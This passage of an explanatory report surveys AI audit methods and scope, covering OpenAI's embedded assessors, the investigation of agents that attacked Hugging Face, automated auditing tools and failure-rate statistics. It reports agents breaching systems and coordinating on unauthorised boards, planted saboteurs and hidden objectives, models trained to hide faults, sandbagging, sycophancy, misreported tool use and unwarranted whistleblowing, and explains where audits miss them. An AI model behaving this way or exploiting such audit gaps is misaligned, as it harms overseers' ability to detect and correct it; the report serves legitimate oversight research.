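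STPA revealed the missing feedback because it requires the analyst to check the feedback for every control action. An analyst using FMEA would have had to suspect the problem already to find it. But FMEA at least ranks risks, however roughly, whereas STPA can produce a long list of scenarios with no indication of which are likely.

STPA also depends on the analyst's diagram of the system. It can reveal failures that nobody had listed, but only among the people and parts the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out the company that supplies the assistant's underlying model, the analysis will not examine that company's control actions, such as changing how the model summarises medical evidence. The diagram can also go out of date. If the office later lets the assistant issue small awards without review, the diagram will still show a reviewer for those awards until someone redraws it.

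### How far AI audits look beyond the model

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could give structure to a disjointed process but would be hard to use at the machine learning industry's fast pace. First reactions can't show whether either method would find more failures.

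In another study that year, *Beyond the ML Model*, a team that included Rismani applied both methods to text-to-image systems. They found hazards in how several models worked together, how users interacted with the product and how development teams dealt with one another. This suggests that the methods can usefully widen an audit's scope, although we cannot tell from a case study how many hazards the methods missed.

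Safety-critical industries have long audited such connections. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) trace these "system integration audits" in aerospace to the 1960s. Among other conditions, they say auditors must test at the level where a fault would occur, so detecting a system-wide fault requires testing the whole system. Even a mature audit regime can fail. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to a control software update released without adequate review and partly to pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors.

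In a review of AI audits, Davis and colleagues started with 4,259 documents and found only 58 that treated system integration as central. Of those 58, 65.5% proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common subject, at 34.5%, while general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems made up 29.3%. They also cite an earlier count of measures used in responsible AI, in which more than 57.3% targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

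These audits examined connections between a system's components, between a system and its surroundings, and between separate systems. The benefits office has all three. The assistant passes drafts to the case software, reviewers use the assistant under pressure to meet their targets, and claimants may use AI tools to write applications. The researchers searched in November 2024, so they may have missed much recent work on AI agents. But the shortage of applied methods suggests that an auditor examining these connections would still have few examples to follow.

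### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that risk can also come from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact inside the company that builds a model, and that harm can arise even if the company never releases the model. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. A single audit could concentrate on one of these areas, as long as audits together covered them all.

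The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument for including unreleased models in audits. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have examined that model.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, draws a similar lesson in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint (the version saved at the end of training) shortly before release. By then the model may already have caused harm inside the company. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded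 evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. However, the events at OpenAI support its point about procedures, because a test of the finished model could not have revealed that staff would see warning signs and fail to pass them on.

Auditing a whole company requires much more information, and the auditors may have to take some of it on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much:

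- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and requires them to rely less on the company's statements. They also take a broader view of risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
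- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would have auditors take still less for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

These levels are most useful when a company is hiding something, but with an unanticipated failure it may have nothing to hide. The managers of the benefits office could answer every question honestly and hand over every record, and the auditors would still miss the inattentive reviewers if nobody thought to examine them. Higher levels should help indirectly, since auditors who see more of an organisation have more chances to notice something odd.

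Access to the model also varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, which are separate from the assurance levels above. At AL1 ("black-box" access), evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers but receive minimal information about it. At AL2, they can see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information. At AL3, they have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it for testing, and receive comprehensive information.

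Deeper access should help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities, but it also risks leaking trade secrets and takes up the company's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. They also note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some assessments last more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a few days will probably stick to the tests they had already prepared, because designing new ones in response to a strange result takes longer.

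### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a well-documented example of negotiated scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms alongside their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days.

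OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the failure's earlier build-up, as the agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It also excluded their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The agreement also limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the nature of the ExploitGym tasks contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something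 worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope.

These limits stopped the investigators from following at least one lead. A researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have explained why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. None of the investigators' questions covered why the warning signs in May had not reached the people who handled the outage in July, which the public learned about from OpenAI's own account.

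On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that behaved strangely in other ways. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for any contact with the main message board. To test how complete the collection now was, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

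Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the report would have been weaker, and readers could not easily have known that it was.

The investigators still could not query the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, although they could ask for more data and sometimes got it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and they said it had not.

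A narrow scope made some sense here. Three people had a few days to understand more than a million message-board entries, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose work they considered unreliable. If they had also examined OpenAI's safeguards and training methods, they would probably have learned less about the attack. They also listed what they left out, so a careful reader can see that the report is not an assessment of OpenAI's safety as a whole.

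### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic went further, pledging to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI said the access would help the organisations "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. How likely they are to do so depends on the terms of each agreement, which differ.

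| Assessor | Remit | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to help with debugging and alignment | Works primarily for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a later assessment of its monitors planned | The first phase covers a single training run |
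| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's remit seems the best suited to finding failures that nobody has listed. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for problems that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns. But it can work only within the chosen run and the agreed access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

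Apollo Research will instead try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, an approach it proposes for evaluators in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own assignment, in which six people have four months to study four areas. OpenAI expresses these areas as claims, for example that training did not give models an incentive for subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The claims are broad enough to leave Apollo plenty of room to look for unexpected forms of subversion, and readers will get a clear answer at the end. A harmful behaviour that isn't subversion, such as flattering users, would still fall outside these claims.

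Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of OpenAI's internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests. A missing test mattered in the case of GPT-4o, and this review could reveal such a gap before it matters. However, OpenAI decides which evaluations Transluce sees. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that it hopes to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

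Critics focused on this difference from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, a recently dismissed OpenAI employee who had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said that OpenAI was quietly abandoning the promise of employee-like access.

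The restrictions on conversations may matter most for unanticipated failures, because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx put it. Apollo can speak only to authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which could discourage employees worried about their own managers. Under rules like these, an assessor might have learned of the warning signs in May only if someone from the team that saw them was already on the approved list, or if the activity appeared in the data OpenAI had agreed to share.

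OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

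Opening everything to outsiders also carries risks, because Slack messages and training code can contain trade secrets and security weaknesses. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but he still welcomes it and considers the four assessors credible.

The assessors can at least tell readers about many of the limits. Apollo may explain how redactions or refused confirmations affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the results. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published record will therefore include requests that OpenAI declined, but not access that nobody thought to request.

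Brundage and colleagues would let auditors make more of these decisions. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and would have auditors define their own criteria and adjust the scope when new issues emerge. OpenAI instead agreed different terms with each of the four organisations. That may be sensible in a pilot, since they are doing different jobs, but it makes their conclusions harder to compare.

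### What the law requires an assessment to cover

Legislation could set a minimum scope that companies can't negotiate away. So far, the rules in Europe and California leave much of the scope unspecified.

The EU's AI Act provides for audits of quality management, the procedures a provider follows when it designs and tests a system. Davis and colleagues find that the Act gives little guidance on what these audits should evaluate, where in a system they should take place, or who should take part. They also cite criticism that the Act focuses more on general-purpose models than on the systems other companies build with them.

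The Act classes a benefits assistant as high-risk if it assesses people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers must design such systems so that human overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which is the problem with the reviewers here. But these providers generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor, and an assessment of the design won't necessarily show how carefully the reviewers are reading a year later.

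Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code does not specify what each would involve. Charnock and colleagues believe their three access levels match these standards. If so, a company could meet the lowest standard while letting evaluators do little more than question the model.

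California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires disclosure instead of an audit. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties in those assessments. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, which an audit of released products would miss.

The Act's definition of a catastrophic risk requires, among other things, that the model contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition fits sudden disasters better than gradual failures. If thousands of people each lost their benefits through a separate wrong decision over several years, there might be no single incident that meets the threshold.

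## How do auditors search for behaviour they have not named in advance?

Auditors can also search within their scope for behaviour that nobody has described. A person can do this by talking to a model and following up anything odd, but one person can hold only a limited number of conversations. Researchers have automated parts of the search in four ways.

Suppose a company sells an AI maths tutor to schools, and the tutor has a fault that nobody named in advance. It sets easier exercises for pupils who make a lot of spelling mistakes, so children who are good at maths but bad at spelling learn less than they could. No single conversation looks wrong, because the tutor is friendly and its maths is correct.

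| Method | What people supply | What they get back | What they still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated auditors | Short descriptions of scenarios, and a scoring guide | Scored conversations | Which scenarios to try, and whether a high score reflects a real fault |
| Investigator agents | A description of a behaviour | Prompts that make the model behave that way | Which behaviours to look for, and whether real users would write such prompts |
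| Model diffing | Two versions of a model, usually with a set of prompts | A list of differences | Which differences are real, and which are harmful |
| Usage clustering | Real conversations | Groups of similar conversations, with summaries | What to group by, and which groups to look into |

### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher first writes seed instructions, each describing a scenario in a few sentences. For the tutor, one seed might be to play a tired twelve-year-old who keeps getting fractions wrong. An auditor model then acts out each scenario with the target, the model under test. The auditor plays the pupil, makes up any files or tools the scenario needs, and adapts to the target's replies. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation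 and try something else.

Next, a judge model reads the transcripts and scores each one from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. One dimension, "misaligned behavior", is meant to cover anything that might be concerning. The researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts, decides whether they show a real problem, and revises the seeds for another round.

A seed is looser than an ordinary test because the conversation can go somewhere its author did not expect. When Anthropic ran its first 111 seeds on 14 models, several models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for in the scenarios. Anthropic had seen such whistleblowing before, but by reading transcripts and then varying the scenarios, its researchers learned that models sometimes did this even when the company was doing nothing wrong. In one scenario, the company was pumping clean water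 into the sea, and its documents explicitly said this was safe.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Petri's built-in collection has grown to more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Test results are less informative when a model can recognise the test, so version 3.0 also has an add-on that runs tests with the real product's instructions and surrounding software.

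Petri could easily miss the tutor's fault. Even if one seed described a pupil who spells badly, the tutor would appear patient and its exercises manageable, so the judge would probably give it a good score. The fault shows up only when someone compares that conversation with one in which the pupil spells well.

### Investigator agents

Transluce, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company, has worked on a method that starts with a behaviour and searches for prompts that produce it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to do this in four steps:

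1. The researchers gave the target model ordinary prompts and recorded its responses.
2. They trained a second model, the investigator, on these pairs in reverse, so that it learned to guess the prompt from the response.
3. The investigator proposed several prompts for each response the researchers wanted. Further training favoured the prompts that made the target more likely to give that response.
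4. They repeated the third step but penalised prompts like those the investigator had already found.

The penalty is there because the investigator otherwise tends to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat the wanted text. If *x* is a prompt and *y* the wanted response, the score in later rounds is

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − λ log *q*(*x* | *y*)

where *p* is the probability that the target gives the response, *q* is the probability that earlier versions of the investigator would have proposed the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A prompt scores well if it works and is unlike the earlier ones. In the second round, for instance, the investigator learned to write a heading that the wanted text would naturally follow.

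Researchers can describe a behaviour in words, instead of specifying an exact response, and have another model check whether the response fits. Li and colleagues used this method to make models state falsehoods (85% success rate) and produce odd behaviours taken from a psychology manual (above 80%). Most of these experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and allowed the investigator only one message.

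Later work by Transluce aims at realistic prompts and at behaviours too rare for ordinary tests to catch. It also gives a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. Describing the behaviour well can be difficult. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce presented Docent, a tool that turns a rough idea such as "sycophancy" into a detailed checklist that human experts can correct.

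An investigator agent can find a specified behaviour in an unexpected place, but it cannot look for a kind of behaviour that nobody has specified. Most of the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Epic were of a known kind but occurred in a place or condition where nobody had looked. If the tutor's auditors asked an investigator to look for exercises well below a pupil's level, it might discover that misspelt messages produce them. The auditors would first have to think of easy exercises as a possible harm.

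### Comparing two versions of a model

Ordinary evaluations test only what their designers had in mind, so they can miss unexpected changes between versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that look for such changes directly. In the simplest method, researchers give both versions the same prompts, and another language model reads the answers and describes how they differ. People then check whether each difference is real and whether it matters.

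Other methods compare the models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks this activity down into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. A feature that is active in only one of the two versions may show how they differ. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved version of the simple method performed about as well as the SAE-based one and usually described differences at a more general level. The improved method is therefore useful to outside auditors, who often have no access to a model's internals.

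Crosscoders, a related technique, learn one set of features for two models, even if the models have different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents them as a first step in finding potential "unknown unknowns" in a new model. Auditors must then confirm by other methods that a feature corresponds to something the model does.

Some evidence suggests that diffing can find a known change. In 2024, researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread applied it to "sleeper agents", models with a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. They isolated features associated with the behaviour, but their method needed two stages of the same model and the data used to train them.

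Diffing might well have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because comparing the old and new versions' answers side by side could have shown more flattery in the new ones. The expert testers who sensed that something was off had informally made the same kind of comparison.

Diffing would reveal that the tutor sets easier exercises for bad spellers only if an update had introduced the fault and the comparison included misspelt messages. A series of small changes, like the quarterly slips of the retailer's refund assistant, may show up only in a comparison with the original version, which the company would need to have kept.

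### Clustering real conversations

Someone or something has to make up the situations in which an automated auditor or an investigator agent tests a model. Usage clustering starts with what people have actually used the model for. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for doing this without having staff read private conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from Clio's results, describes how the system works:

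1. A model reads each conversation and extracts a "facet", such as a short description of what the user asked for. It has instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions and summarises each group.
3. It removes groups with few conversations or few users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
4. Another model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, to catch personal details that have slipped through.
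5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can browse them.

The analyst doesn't need to know in advance what the groups will be. If thousands of pupils were asking the maths tutor for advice about bullying, those requests would form their own group. A system like this could also help when privacy rules stop engineers from reading conversations, as happened when Anthropic was looking for the bugs in Claude.

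But someone still has to choose the facet by which conversations are grouped. If the tutor's company groups them by what pupils ask for, it will get groups such as "help with fractions" and "long division", with the conversations containing overly easy exercises scattered among them. To see the fault directly, the analyst would have to extract both the difficulty of the exercises and the quality of the pupil's spelling, which they would do only if they already suspected a connection. The company's best hope may be that enough pupils complain about easy exercises for those complaints to form their own group.

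The privacy rules also make rare problems harder to see. With a minimum of 50 conversations, a fault that affects 40 a week would be hidden in a weekly analysis but would probably be visible in a monthly one. Lowering the minimum would reveal such faults sooner but increase the risk of exposing individuals. *Clio* acknowledges that, even with the minimum in place, its safeguards could all fail in the same way, or a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anybody in it.

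### Searches where the answer is known

To measure how well a search works, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered this objective. The result is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

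Researchers can have AI agents repeatedly play an auditing game, in which the agents look for a model's hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with such a model, search its training data and inspect its internals. Working alone, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

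A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of varied conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

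On its own, the automated audit would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, and some of those transcripts contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. But this evidence was lost when the system averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The first of Claude's infrastructure bugs had also had too small an effect on an average to be noticed.

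This was easier than finding an unanticipated failure because the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage, and Petri had a scoring dimension for it. The saboteurs also made no special effort to evade the audit.

AuditBench comes closer to a search for unnamed behaviour, because its investigator knows only that some behaviour has been planted. The benchmark contains 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, which include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and growing increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it.

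The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), not counting tool output, and then made 10 guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a hit if any guess was right, and they repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
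| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of those three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

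The best results depended on the helper, another AI model that writes many varied prompts. When the agent had to use the text-continuation technique on its own, it did not try the technique in two thirds of its runs.

A search can uncover a condition that was not given to the agent, as one of the planted behaviours shows. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the helper had the model write messages as if it were the user, the model wrote as users who mentioned working there. The agent followed up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

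Tools that examine a model's internals were less successful. They helped somewhat with the models easiest to audit, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at auditing models with the stronger training against confession. Hit rates depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all the tools, they ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

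### How open the search really is

These methods arguably replace one list of failures with a less obvious one. Seeds describe situations that somebody thought might cause trouble, and the judge's dimensions reflect problems that Anthropic's researchers had come across. Anthropic said in 2025 that Petri depended on people for good hypotheses, because models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

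AuditBench shows how Petri's standard seeds, which mostly concern dramatic situations such as a chance to sabotage something important, can narrow a search. Agents that read transcripts produced from these seeds questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with transcripts spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the transcripts almost never raised. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with transcripts found a model that deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs for agents with only ordinary chat. But they found a model that withheld information to protect animals in 37 runs, compared with 60 for the agents with only ordinary chat.

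Supporters of automated auditing reasonably argue that a broad search does not need to name a failure exactly. In the sabotage test, many of the incriminating transcripts had high scores for "bizarre" behaviour, a category vague enough to cover things its designers had not imagined. Anthropic's agents also found what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which Claude's conversations drifted towards mystical themes, something auditors would probably not have put on a checklist. Anthropic describes Petri's seeds as examples for users to adapt, and a company could write new ones from customer complaints or from unusual groups of real conversations. Today's models may also be better at inventing scenarios than those of 2025.

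The judge is another source of expectations, and its scores are not always consistent. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 tended to give OpenAI's models lower misalignment scores than other judges did. Using several judges from different companies should reduce this bias, but they could still all overlook the same harm.

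Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them through brief training on a single subject, which can leave clear traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a fault that emerges more diffusely may be harder to detect. They trained their models in several ways to allow for this, and the low hit rates for the hardest type suggest that they partly succeeded. An auditor of a real model also doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

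In one respect, however, the planted behaviours are harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas GPT-4o was openly flattering after its update. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat alone. If most natural failures are this open, the hit rates could understate how well a search would work in practice. A model that deliberately hid its behaviour would be harder to catch. In a separate auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, ordinary chat access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

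False alarms also take up auditors' time. An AuditBench agent gets credit if one of its 10 guesses is correct, but a real auditor would not know which one was correct and would have to check them all. The tool meant to make models more honest performed badly partly because it led them to admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then wasted time investigating. In the sabotage test, the researcher was slightly suspicious of even the harmless models because they also did some worrying things. He said he would have followed these up in a real audit.

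Two hours of one person's time is not much for an audit of five models, and holding 2,100 conversations himself would have taken him far longer. But a company could make the mistake of saving those two hours too by relying on the averages and summaries, which missed two of the three saboteurs.

Audits are particularly weak at catching gradual failures. One AuditBench model became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Treutlein and colleagues expect similar difficulty with a model that does slightly worse work than it could. Each mistake would look honest, so the auditor would have to measure average performance over many tasks, and they had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. The maths tutor's fault is similar, since any one easy exercise is harmless and the problem shows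 only in the pattern across many pupils.

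## What does it show when an audit finds nothing?

An audit that finds no failures shows that the failures it could have detected are probably rare under the conditions it tested. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common they could still be. If auditors find some failures, they can use the Good-Turing estimate and capture-recapture to roughly gauge how much they missed.

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions about medicines in a million conversations a day, and the company hires auditors to check it for dangerous advice.

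### No failures in 3,000 conversations

The auditors hold 3,000 test conversations and find no dangerous advice. The assistant may never give any, or it may give it so seldom that 3,000 conversations missed it by luck. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule of three finds the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

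The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean conversations, the auditors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But at a million conversations a day, that could mean up to 1,000 cases of dangerous advice daily. To bring the limit down to one case a day, they would need 3 million clean conversations.

Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, warns that reading 3/*n* as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. 3/*n* is an upper limit, and the true rate could be anywhere between zero and that limit.

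The rule also depends on the auditors recognising every failure they see. If they recognise only half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises reviewers of drug studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

Counting independent trials can also be difficult. In the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. If conversations from the same seed tend to go the same way, a clean audit may give little more evidence than 700 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 0.43% instead of 0.14%.

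### OpenAI's clean audit

After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, its researchers audited about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 4 cases per million, but the researchers made the more cautious claim that no new kind occurred in more than about 29 per million.

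Their limit is higher because they assumed the audit might miss a behaviour that appeared fewer than 10 times, and because they allowed for up to 10 new kinds of behaviour. A behaviour that occurs 29 times per million should appear about 20 times in 700,000 samples, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. For 10 such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 5%.

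This calculation still assumes that the audit catches everything that appears 10 times or more. The evidence for that is limited to one fairly common fault called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers' automated audit detected the fault when they later ran it on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1.

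### When tests differ from real use

Before a release, auditors have no real traffic from the new model to sample. Williams and colleagues approximated it by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting them off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. One advantage is that such conversations don't look like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

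The simulations generally predicted the rates of known misbehaviour to within a factor of two to five. But the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the live product, such as how tools behaved. An audit can therefore badly underestimate a failure even when it uses real customers' questions.

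Outside auditors may have to use older, public conversations. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

Drift after the audit can also make the limit outdated. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that users may adapt to a system's answers. At OpenAI, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

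### Kinds of failure seen only once

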